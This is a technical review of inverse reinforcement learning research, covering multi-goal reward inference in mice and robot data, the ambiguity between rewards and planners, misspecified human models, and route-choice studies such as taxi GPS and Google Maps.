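Sheng and colleagues first simulated an agent that heads for one corner of a 5-by-5 grid but may give up and return to the start. Its chance of giving up rises by 15 percentage points with every barrier it hits, up to 90 per cent. The learner can't see how many barriers the agent has hit and has to infer their effect from 1,024 trajectories. The table shows the average error in the value of each state when an agent acts on the learned reward.

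| Method | Error for reaching the corner | Error for giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two goals | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Zhu and colleagues, two goals | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| One reward, same reward solver | 2.06 | 6.74 |
| One reward, maximum causal entropy | 5.32 | 6.67 |

PRISM had the lowest error for giving up, and its inferred goal changed sharply after repeated collisions, as it should. Sheng and colleagues write that it also had the lowest error for reaching the corner, but their figures show a lower error for a single reward. That reward seems to have captured the corner goal at the expense of the other goal, so it would look adequate if only the corner goal were tested.

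### Thirsty mice and a robot arm

The most widely used real data come from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), for which Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues left mice in a dark maze overnight. Sheng and colleagues used recordings of ten thirsty mice, cut into 238 stretches of 500 steps each. With three goals, PRISM produced one policy that led to the water, one that led back to the entrance and one that wandered through the outer branches with no clear target. The inferred switches often coincided with visits to the water or the entrance, although the method had no labels for these events.

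They also applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings in which people operate a robot arm by remote control. They sorted the camera images into 2,048 states and the arm's movements into 32 actions. With four goals, the segments appeared to correspond to approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments.

The next table shows how well PRISM fitted recordings held out of training. I converted the reported average log-likelihoods into the typical probability given to each observed action.

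| Number of goals | Mouse labyrinth | BridgeData V2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

On the mouse data, Ke and colleagues' method reached 0.48 with three goals. However, PRISM's figures may not be forecasts, because in these experiments the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse or robot has just taken. Suppose the café goal gives a left turn a probability of 0.9 and the library goal gives a right turn 0.9. The network can put all its weight on the café after a left turn and on the library after a right turn, so either turn scores 0.9. A forecast made before the turn could not give both turns a probability of 0.9.

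If Sheng and colleagues scored the held-out recordings with these weights, as their formulas imply, the scores overstate how well PRISM would predict the next move. Extra goals would then raise the score partly by giving the network more policies to choose from after it has seen the move. The penalties on rapid changes limit this for the mice, but the researchers set them to zero for the robot. A fairer test would hide the current action from the network until it had assigned the weights.

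### How many goals does a mouse have?

Even with a true forecast, researchers would still have to choose the number of goals. The mouse scores keep rising up to six goals, though the gains shrink after the third. Sheng and colleagues chose three because the maze has two obvious destinations, the third goal could represent exploration, and Ke and colleagues had also used three. For the robot, they stopped at four because with more goals the segments became too short to name.

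Zhu and colleagues compared models of thirsty mice in the same maze using the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts a penalty for every extra parameter, and found that a model with two goals scored best. They called the goals "thirsty" and "tired". Yet Rosenberg and colleagues reported that the animals spent 90 per cent of their time in the maze exploring. The two analyses divided the recordings differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. The number of goals the criterion favours also depends on the rest of the model. If the model handles exploration or memory badly, an extra goal may improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty without corresponding to anything the mouse wants.

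### Clustering behaviour before inferring rewards

Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, group trajectories before inferring rewards. They train a neural network to give similar trajectories similar codes, group the trajectories by code without fixing the number of groups, and then run ordinary IRL on each group. Like the early methods, theirs assumes one goal per trajectory.

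The researchers give several reasons for learning the groups separately from the rewards. When one process learns both, a failure in either can spoil the other, and it is hard to tell which failed first. Many such methods also require the number of goals in advance. In a simulated pushing task with six goals, a competing method sorted the trajectories fairly well when set to find six groups, but much less well when set to find three or 12. Learning the groups separately also lets the researchers inspect the behaviour before assuming anything about rewards, and add new behaviour without retraining everything.

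Their method grouped the trajectories perfectly in three of five simulated robot tasks. In a fourth, where an arm had to reach one of six targets, it found 12 groups. It had separated the two ways the elbow could bend to reach each target. That distinction is useful to someone who wants to control the elbow, but the true reward depended only on the distance between the fingertip and the target. Behaviour-first clustering can split one goal into several groups, and it can also merge different goals that lead to the same behaviour, such as walking to a café and walking to the bank next door.

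Correct groups did not guarantee correct rewards either. Mone and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards on a scale that ignores potential shaping, where zero is a perfect match and uncorrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart. With perfect grouping, the distance was still 0.34 for the pushing task (a correlation of roughly 0.77) and 0.56 for a hopping robot (a correlation of about 0.36). In the reaching task, the separate rewards for each elbow posture were 0.71 from the true reward, and combining the two postures for each target reduced this to 0.54. The trained policies nevertheless imitated the demonstrators better than the competing method's policies did.

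### A new goal, a mistake or one richer preference

Suppose a person who seems to be walking to the library turns towards the café. If they still want the library, they make this turn by mistake with probability 0.02. If they have changed their mind, they make it with probability 0.9, and people change their minds at any given corner with probability 0.05. A mistake has a weight of 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 and a change of goal has a weight of 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so a change of goal is more than twice as likely. If the probability of a mistaken turn is 0.1 instead of 0.02, the weight of a mistake rises to 0.095, which makes it about twice as likely as a change of goal. The inferred goal therefore depends on the assumed error rate, and systematic human errors make that rate harder to specify.

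Someone who took a wrong turn will usually go back within a few corners, so carrying on suggests that the person changed their mind. But carrying on also fits a single preference that depends on something the observer left out. Perhaps the person always prefers coffee to books after a bad night's sleep. If the observer includes sleep in the state, one reward explains why the person chooses coffee on some mornings and books on others.

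The mouse data have the same problem. The water port in the labyrinth gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so even a mouse that wanted only water had reason to leave after drinking and come back later. If the state leaves out the time since the last drink, this looks like a change of goal. With the robot, a typical recording passed through only about eight of the 2,048 states, so each state covered many moments. When the arm reaches, grips and lifts within one state, the operator can seem to have several goals despite having only one, such as putting a pot on the stove. The class that combined approaching an object with leaving it also looks more like a type of movement than a goal.

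Memory could also explain behaviour that looks like switching between goals. Zhu and colleagues studied mice that had to choose between two water spouts, only one of which worked at a time. They inferred three goals, which they called exploitation, exploration and disengagement. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* uses a few internal memory states to explain choices in a similar experiment. A mouse may want water throughout and change only its belief about which spout is working.

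Experiments, such as changing the animal's needs, could separate these explanations better than more recordings of the same behaviour. Zhu and colleagues fitted their model separately to mice with free access to water, and found a goal of exploring in place of the one driven by thirst. This is good evidence that thirst affects the inferred goals. A stronger test would be to learn the rewards from thirsty mice and then predict what the same mice do after a drink, changing only the weight on each goal.

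Researchers could also move the water. Once a mouse has found the new place, it should head there if it is pursuing water, but keep returning to the old place if it is following a habit. Sheng and colleagues did not test their inferred rewards in a changed maze.

Planning ahead would help distinguish changing goals from a single richer preference. PRISM and the method of Zhu and colleagues compute each goal's policy as though that goal would last for ever. But someone who knows they will want coffee later might choose a route to the library that passes the café, or bring a flask. If people regularly prepare for their next goal, a model that treats goals as separate will wrongly attribute those preparations to the current goal.

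Another check is to run the method on a simulated agent with one reward, occasional mistakes and some memory, and count how many goals the method infers. If it infers three, then inferring three from a mouse's behaviour is weak evidence that the mouse has three goals.

Evidence other than behaviour can also help, but it must be specific to the goal. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared rewards inferred from the behaviour of freely moving mice with measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in signalling reward, and found a correlation of about 0.3. This suggests the two are related, but the correlation accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation and does not show whether a mouse was looking for water or for the way out. An observer studying people can ask them at random moments where they are going, and compare their answers with goals inferred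 without using those answers.

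## What if the person does not plan rationally?

The goal an observer infers from a person's mistake depends on how the observer thinks people make mistakes. The soft-optimal formula allows only random mistakes, but people also err systematically. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. An observer who assumes random errors can't tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. An observer who assumes the student overvalues immediate rewards may infer that the student loves writing through the night. A machine acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

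### A reward and a way of planning

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into a policy, so it contains all of the person's reasoning and biases. They assume that the observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), but knows it perfectly in every situation.

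If the observer assumes nothing about how the person plans, every reward is consistent with every behaviour, because the person's planner could be one that produces the observed policy π whatever the reward is.

A less contrived alternative reverses both the planner and the reward. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. The person in the heater example likes warmth and, slightly, the customary buttons. Someone with the opposite tastes, who hates warmth and usually picks the button that is worse for them, would press the same buttons with the same probabilities. Rewiring the heater distinguished a liking for warmth from a liking for a button, but it can't distinguish these two people, because both would respond identically to the new wiring.

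### Why simplicity does not select the true pair

The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. They compare the true pair with three degenerate ones:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
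- The person receives a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person receives −1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Their argument has four steps:

1. A short program can apply a planner to a reward, so any pair that explains π also generates it. No pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
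2. A few extra lines turn a program for π into any of the degenerate pairs, so these are close to the minimum.
3. Reversing the planner and the reward takes little more than two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one.
4. The true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it contains information that π lacks, namely which choices were mistakes and how bad they were.

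The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express these operations briefly, but the fourth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by citing an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full description of the planner would have to include such details. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their own minds, so there may be no short procedure for separating wants from errors.

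The conjecture could be false, because the shortest way to describe human behaviour may be to describe what people want and how they think. The true pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones. Even so, the observer would have no good reason to prefer the true pair to its reverse, because the third step doesn't depend on the conjecture. A simplicity prior typically halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of program, so a difference of ten bits would favour one pair by about 1,000 to 1. That difference could come from how the programming language happens to write "largest" and "smallest" rather than from anything about the person.

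Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate pairs near the minimum complexity. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out the three pairs above, but the observer could still meet the requirement by using one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

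### What assumptions about people add

People infer each other's preferences every day and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it.

One such assumption is that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. It rules out the person who hates warmth and keeps pressing the wrong button, but not the second degenerate pair, in which the person wants to do exactly what they do and succeeds every time. Assuming a high degree of rationality even favours this pair, because every bias then counts as a preference. To exclude it, the observer also needs an assumption about the reward, such as that it depends on where people end up and not on what they do to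 get there.

Psychology can supply more specific assumptions. Some researchers model particular biases, such as short planning horizons, and infer the strength of each bias along with the person's preferences. Others suggest treating biases as an efficient use of limited thinking power in the environments where people evolved. A theory of efficient thinking would then supply the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this approach seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

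Evidence of what happens in the person's brain could also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that his cards are better. Her call fits both explanations. If we could see that she worked out her chances of winning from the cards and called because they were above one half, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know what the signals in her brain represented.

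### Do more tasks help?

Shah and colleagues assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. A single planner D must then explain the behaviour in every task i, given that task's environment wᵢ and reward Rᵢ. If the person behaves differently on two tasks in the same environment, this rules out a planner that ignores the reward.

It does not rule out the reversed planner. Define D′(w, R) = D(w, −R). Then for every task,

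D′(wᵢ, −Rᵢ) = D(wᵢ, Rᵢ)

The reversed planner, paired with all the rewards reversed, therefore fits behaviour across a thousand tasks as well as it fits behaviour in one. This pair is also as consistent across tasks as the original planner and rewards, and about as simple.

A single task with a known reward can let the observer rule out the reversed planner. Suppose the observer knows that a driver taking a friend to hospital wants to get there quickly, and the driver takes the shortest route. The reversed planner would have taken the longest route. If the driver plans in the same way on other trips, the observer can also rule out the reversed planner for trips whose goals are unknown.

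Knowing only part of the reward is enough to tell a soft-optimal planner from a reversed one, which favours the worse option, if that part varies between tasks. In the parking example, we know that the near space is worth 1 on a quick stop and 2 with heavy shopping, but not how much the driver values courtesy. The driver takes the considerate far space with log-odds of 1 on quick stops and 0 on shopping trips. A soft-optimal driver who values courtesy at 2 fits both. A reversed driver would have to value courtesy at 0 on quick stops and 2 on shopping trips, so no single value fits, because a reversed driver would take the near space less often when it is worth more.

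This settles the sign but does not identify every bias. Suppose another driver values courtesy at 1, counts the near space at half its real worth when choosing, and has half the noise level. The log-odds are 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 for the quick stop and 2 × (1 − 1) = 0 for the shopping trip, the same as for the first driver. To tell the two drivers apart, the observer would need a task where the whole reward is known, or some evidence about how the driver thinks.

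### Learning the planner from thousands of tasks

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested whether an observer could learn a demonstrator's biases from data. Their simulated demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards. One demonstrator was optimal and five had biases:

- The naive discounter gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones.
- The sophisticated discounter foresaw this temptation and took a detour to avoid it.
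- The myopic demonstrator could see only nearby rewards.
- The overconfident demonstrator underestimated the chance that a move would go astray.
- The underconfident demonstrator overestimated it.

Each of the six also had a noisy version, which made 12 demonstrators in all.

The researchers represented the planner with a neural network whose structure imitates a standard planning calculation. They could adjust the network to fit known rewards and behaviour, or hold it fixed and adjust the rewards. Their first method trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. Their second method, which had no known rewards, trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together on 8,000 tasks. Starting from an optimal planner assumes that the demonstrator is close to rational. Both methods also assumed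 that the reward depended only on the square.

An optimal agent then planned with each inferred reward. The table gives the true reward the agent earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column gives the percentage of the optimal demonstrator's actions that each method predicted after the walls moved.

| How the observer modelled the planner | Average, 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Noisy naive discounter | Actions predicted |
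|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 98.5 | 62.0 |
| Started as optimal, then adjusted | 86.4 | 88.5 | 75.8 | 63.6 |
| Assumed noisy | 79.7 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 59.8 |
| Assumed optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 52.8 | 61.3 |
| Learned from scratch with the rewards | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| Exact calculation instead of a network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 47.7 | 25.7 |

The version that learned everything from scratch predicted actions best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. It scored 2.6 for each of the 12 demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on the behaviour. This is an example of planner-reward ambiguity, where a model can predict behaviour well without identifying the rewards behind it.

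Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average, but most of the gain came from handling noise. An observer who knew only whether each demonstrator was noisy, and chose between the two fixed assumptions accordingly, would have averaged 85.7, which is 0.7 points below the method without known rewards and 3.8 below the method with them. Learning the biases made a large difference only for the two noisy discounters, and only with known rewards. Part of the reason is that, in these grids, a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square still reveals where it is.

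Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner improved results much less than using an approximate network worsened them. For the optimal demonstrator, replacing the network with an exact calculation raised the score from about 87 to 98. But the exact calculation scored below 9 for two of the noisy demonstrators, so on average it did worse than either learning method. The researchers didn't test an exact calculation with the right noise level, which would have been a fairer comparison.

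Some researchers who assume that biases stay the same across tasks describe this assumption as very strong, because people may have special rules of thumb for each kind of task. For example, someone who judges driving times well may still underestimate how long it takes to write a paper. If we learned a model of their planning from their driving, we would then misinterpret their missed deadlines.

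### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

An observer who can't learn the planner has to assume one, and the assumption will be at least slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) identify which errors are harmless, given unlimited data, under two standards. The weaker requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward in the observed environment, while the stronger requires it to rank every pair of policies as the true reward does.

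| Assumed choice rule | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimiser | None | None, since even the right rule does not reveal the ranking |
| Ramachandran and Amir's rule | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often in every state | A wrong noise level only |
| Soft-optimal | No simple description | A wrong noise level only |

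For example, suppose a motorway, a back road and a farm track are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a person, who takes the motorway on 90 per cent of trips and each of the others on 5 per cent. An observer who uses Ramachandran and Amir's rule would correctly infer that the motorway is best, but would wrongly infer that the back road and the track are equally good. This mistake matters only when the motorway is closed and the observer has to choose between the other two.

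Errors about the discount factor or the dynamics are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that if potential shaping never changes the behaviour a choice rule predicts, an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor is not guaranteed to find the right optimal policies. This applies to all the usual noisy rules, in any environment where actions make a difference. They prove a similar theorem for wrong dynamics.

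Suppose a person can eat a ready meal now, worth 1, or cook a dinner worth 3 that takes two time steps. The person's discount factor is 0.5, so the dinner counts for 0.5² × 3 = 0.75. A soft-optimal person chooses the ready meal on 56 per cent of evenings. An observer who knows that the ready meal is worth 1, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9, solves 1 − 0.81x = 0.25 and infers that the dinner is worth x = 0.93. The observer has mistaken the person's impatience for not liking the dinner much. If both meals were available immediately, the person would choose the dinner 88 per cent of the time, but the observer would predict 48 per cent.

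A second task can reveal this error. If another dinner, also worth 3, takes only one step, the person chooses the ready meal on 38 per cent of evenings. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would infer that this dinner is worth 1.67, even though the person likes both dinners equally. If the observer knows that the dinners are equally good, they can use the two tasks to work out both the discount factor, 0.5, and the dinners' value, 3.

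This works only if the person discounts by the same factor at every step. People often seem to discount hyperbolically, so that value drops steeply at first and more gently later. Suppose a dinner worth 3 counts for 3/2 when it is one step away, 3/3 at two steps and 3/4 at three. An observer who assumes a constant discount factor can fit the first two choices exactly with a factor of 0.67 and a dinner worth 2.25. At three steps, the observer predicts that the person will choose the ready meal 58 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 56 per cent. The observer would need more than 2,000 evenings to detect that difference, even though the dinner's inferred value is a quarter too low.

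The 2022 theorems treat two rewards as either equivalent or not, so they don't measure how much harm a small error does. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Restricting the possible rewards can remove some of this risk. For example, if only one event has a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, so getting it wrong does no harm.

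### A person who is still learning

Most IRL methods assume a fixed policy, but someone who has just subscribed to a film service may watch many genres before discovering that they like thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from the behaviour of someone who is still learning what they like.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that their average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero. The observer can then do almost as well as the person by guessing at each step that the person's last choice was the best. With rewards between 0 and 1, following these guesses loses at most 1 more in total than the person loses while learning. But the observer may never learn how much the person values the other options. Someone who always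 watches thrillers may find every other genre worthless, or may like all genres equally. They prove that under this assumption, no algorithm can guarantee that its average error in estimating the rewards shrinks to zero.

The result is better if the person chooses according to the exponential formula, using estimates of the rewards that gradually become accurate. The observer estimates the rewards by counting how often the person makes each choice and taking logarithms. Suppose someone splits their first 100 films evenly between thrillers and comedies, then settles into watching thrillers 80 per cent of the time. The true difference in reward is log 4 = 1.39. After 200 films the observer estimates 0.62, because the early exploration still makes up half the record. After 1,000 films the estimate rises to 1.21.

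If the total error in the person's own estimates grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error also tends to zero. The bound is weaker when the person rarely chooses some options. The observer also has to know the noise level. In tasks with several states, the method estimates the value of each action, so the ambiguity from potential shaping remains. If the person keeps taking up new tasks, most of the record may come from the early phase of each task, when the person's estimates are worst.

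### Preferences, errors and beliefs

Economists use the same soft-optimal formula in dynamic discrete choice models but interpret its randomness differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists attribute the randomness to things the person can see and the observer can't. IRL researchers treat it as a preference for varied choices or, in Ramachandran and Amir's version, as error.

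The same choice data can come from errors or from good reasons that vary from day to day, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to help. In the first junction example, the motorway is worth 2 and the back road 1, and the person takes the motorway on 73 per cent of mornings. If they take the back road by mistake, they get 1.73 on average, and a machine that always took the motorway would raise this to 2. If they take the back road because something makes it better that morning, they already get 2.31 on average, and the machine would reduce this to 2.

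Beliefs add more unknowns. In the heater example, the observer gets two independent numbers from behaviour, one for each room, and has to use them to infer four rewards, a discount factor and four beliefs about where each button leads. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL methods that learn directly from recorded transitions implicitly make the same assumption.

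When the assumption fails, a second environment can make the inference worse. Suppose the electrician swaps the heater's wiring without telling the person who likes warmth. Until the person notices, they keep pressing "switch" in the cold room with probability 0.80. An observer who thinks the person knows about the swap has b + w/2 = 1.39 from the original wiring and b − w/2 = 1.39 from the new one. Solving these gives w = 0 and b = 1.39, so the observer concludes that the person doesn't care about warmth and just likes the customary buttons.

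A task with a known reward can reveal a person's beliefs, just as it can reveal their planner. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win. Given that goal and some restrictions on what the players might believe, their choices of where to serve show how likely they thought each serve was to succeed. But we can't infer their beliefs in other tasks from their beliefs about serving, so known rewards may help less with false beliefs than with a general habit such as impatience.

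A false belief can also make a person's preferences easier to see. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person near a hole can go up towards one reward or down towards another. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from their choice which one they prefer. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

Rawat and Rust report that there is still relatively little work on telling whether poor choices come from an inability to optimise or from false beliefs. In the heater example, the observer could tell the person about the new wiring. If the person then starts pressing "stay" in the cold room, they had a false belief. If they believe the observer and still press "switch", they may like the button or be acting out of habit, and their behaviour alone doesn't show which.

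## What do studies of real human behaviour show?

Most of the experiments so far used simulated demonstrators, whose true rewards the researchers knew. Real people's true rewards are unknown, so researchers usually test whether a model predicts choices that weren't used to fit it, or ask people to judge the result. Some researchers tell participants what to prefer, so that they know the right answer, but then they aren't studying the participants' own preferences.

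Route choice is the best-developed case. Each trip's destination is recorded, and a driver's dislike of tolls, narrow lanes or left turns probably carries over from one trip to the next.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

For *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 quantities, such as the miles driven on local roads and the number of hard left turns. They assumed that the weights on these quantities did not depend on the destination, and fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers. They discarded about 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, and used a fifth of the rest for fitting. For each of the other 7,403 trips, they predicted the route from its start and end points.

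On average, the fastest route shared 72.4 per cent of its distance with the driver's route, and the route predicted by the learned weights shared 78.8 per cent. The learned weights also raised the share of trips predicted at least 90 per cent correctly from 43.1 to 53.0 per cent. Two other ways of learning weights from the same trips raised it to 46.6 and 50.8 per cent, so most of the gain did not depend on the maximum entropy principle.

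The fastest-route model is a useful baseline because it uses the driver's destination and the map but no information about preferences. However, it estimated travel time only from the speed of each road. A driver who only wanted to arrive quickly would still avoid left turns if they meant waiting for oncoming traffic, and IRL would infer a dislike of left turns. Some of IRL's improvement over the baseline may therefore come from better estimates of travel time.

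### A hundred million trips

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied IRL to a road network with about 200 million states. They trained on 110 million trips and evaluated on 10 million, all from a two-week period. Rawat and Rust call it the largest published real-world application of IRL that they know of. One baseline was the fastest route, and the other added penalties that engineers had tuned by hand for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

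The table gives results for nine metropolitan areas. An exact match means the model chose the whole route the person took. Overlap is the percentage of road links in either the model's route or the person's that appear in both. The two-wheelers were vehicles such as mopeds and scooters.

| How the model chose routes | Cars, exact match | Cars, overlap | Two-wheelers, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
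| Fastest route | 40.3% | 65.7% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 68.2% | 44.8% |
| Learned weighted sum of road features | 45.5% | 69.7% | 49.4% |
| Learned neural network | 46.3% | 69.6% | 50.0% |
| Neural network plus a separate reward for every link | 50.3% | 70.9% | 55.6% |

Barnes and colleagues report that the last of these models raised exact matches for cars worldwide from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. For two-wheelers, which they could test only in the nine areas, the relative gain was 24.1 per cent. Overlap for cars rose by only three percentage points worldwide, so many of the new exact matches had probably been close matches before.

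The choice of IRL algorithm mattered much less than the form of the reward. With the largest reward model, three algorithms scored between 49.9 and 50.3 per cent for cars. The highest-scoring one assumes that a driver considers every possible route for the next few steps and then follows the single best route from there. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, but the algorithm's lead of 0.2 points over maximum entropy IRL is weak evidence that they do.

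### Better predictions without better knowledge of preferences

Driving suits IRL better than most human activities because the destination is known, the map is nearly complete, and mapping companies already measure most of what drivers care about. Even so, a model's route predictions can improve without its estimate of drivers' preferences becoming more accurate.

In the nine areas, giving every link its own reward produced just over half of the learned model's gain over the hand-tuned penalties for cars. One link in Nottingham has a gate that is never closed. The map wrongly listed the road as private because of the gate, so the hand-tuned model sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The learned model gave the link a large positive reward, which cancelled the error. That reward need not reflect a preference for gated roads, and it doesn't help predict what Nottingham drivers would do in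 Leeds.

A flexible reward can capture many things besides preferences. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, gives the example of a traveller who avoids a toll road. The traveller may mind the price, have to reach a school by a deadline, lack access to a vehicle or not know about the road. Congestion or a gap in the location data could also explain the recorded route. In the Google Maps study, people were using the app to navigate, so some may have taken a road because the app suggested it. The researchers separated training from evaluation trips by date, so the same commute could appear in both sets. A model could then predict a driver's habit correctly without learning the reason for it.

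Exact matches also test only which route the model ranks first. In the first junction example, the motorway was worth 2 and the back road 1. A model that valued the motorway at 4 would make the same prediction and get the same score, but it would greatly overestimate how much delay the driver would tolerate on the motorway.

As with the heater, new goals in an unchanged environment do not remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. Suppose a river divides a town, and a driver loses 2 units of reward each time they cross it northwards and gains 2 each time they cross southwards. This changes the total reward of every route between two given places by the same amount, so it never affects which route the driver takes. But someone advising the driver on whether to take a job across the river would need to know about these rewards.

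Economists often want to predict the effect of a change that has no precedent, and past choices are a poor test of such predictions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danes' preferences from their choices under those taxes. They predicted that lower taxes on new cars and higher taxes on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce pollution. Correctly predicting other car purchases under the old taxes would not show whether this is right.

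### From routes to whole days

In a review of work published up to August 2026, Tran, Bui and Mai report that Zhao and Liang (2023) learned a reward from taxi trips in Shanghai and used it to predict routes to destinations excluded from training. This is a stronger test than predicting trips to destinations included in training, but the city and its roads stayed the same.

More recent studies model whole days, in which the same person may work, shop and collect a child from school. Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a large travel survey and used it to generate daily schedules for people whose circumstances were held out of the training data. Each resident described only one day, so the data can't show whether anyone's preferences stayed the same from one day to the next. Liang and colleagues (2026) learned a policy from travel surveys in Singapore and turned it into readable rules,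 but these may describe the policy accurately without describing what the residents wanted.

Tran, Bui and Mai conclude that the evidence is still limited on how well such models predict responses to real interventions, such as a new toll, or transfer from one network to another.

### Preferences supplied by the researcher

Two studies from 2026 inferred rewards from people's answers about several robot tasks. In *CRED* (2026), participants answered six questions about which robot behaviour they preferred in a tabletop task and six more in a navigation task. The instructions defined the true reward, so the researchers could measure how well the inferred reward correlated with it. Their method of choosing questions did better than two alternatives on both tasks, though on the tabletop task it was not significantly more accurate than one of them. A few participants' answers led to unusually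 poor results on the tabletop task, perhaps because those people had not followed the instructions.

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants answered ten questions on each of two tasks involving a robot and a mug of coffee. They were told that the robot should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and a person.

Studies like these include real human mistakes, which most simulations lack, and the researchers still know the preference to be recovered. They measure how well people can communicate a preference. They can't show whether someone who worries about a laptop in one task also worries about it in another, because the researchers told participants to worry about it in both.

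### The same person on two tasks

The most informative study design is to fit a reward function to a person's behaviour in some tasks, use it to predict their choices in other tasks, and compare the predictions with those of a model that knows only the task goal. *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues, 2021) tested this design with 19 graduate students. Each student did a six-step assembly task in about four minutes and built a model aeroplane in 17 steps in about nine minutes. The students didn't know that the researchers would use one task to predict the other. They rated the physical and mental effort of every action in both tasks.

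The researchers used maximum entropy IRL to infer six weights for each student from the short task. Two were for continuing with the same part or the same tool, and four were for doing physically or mentally demanding steps early or late. These weights predicted 86.6 per cent of the student's actions on the aeroplane. Picking at random from the actions possible at each step predicted 54.3 per cent, and random weights on the same six features predicted 82.8 per cent.

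Most of the improvement over random actions therefore came from the features, the effort ratings and the assumption that people plan ahead. The student's own weights added 3.8 percentage points, or about two-thirds of a step per aeroplane. They helped most at the start, when three actions were possible. The model correctly predicted the first action for 11 of the 19 students, compared with about six expected from guessing.

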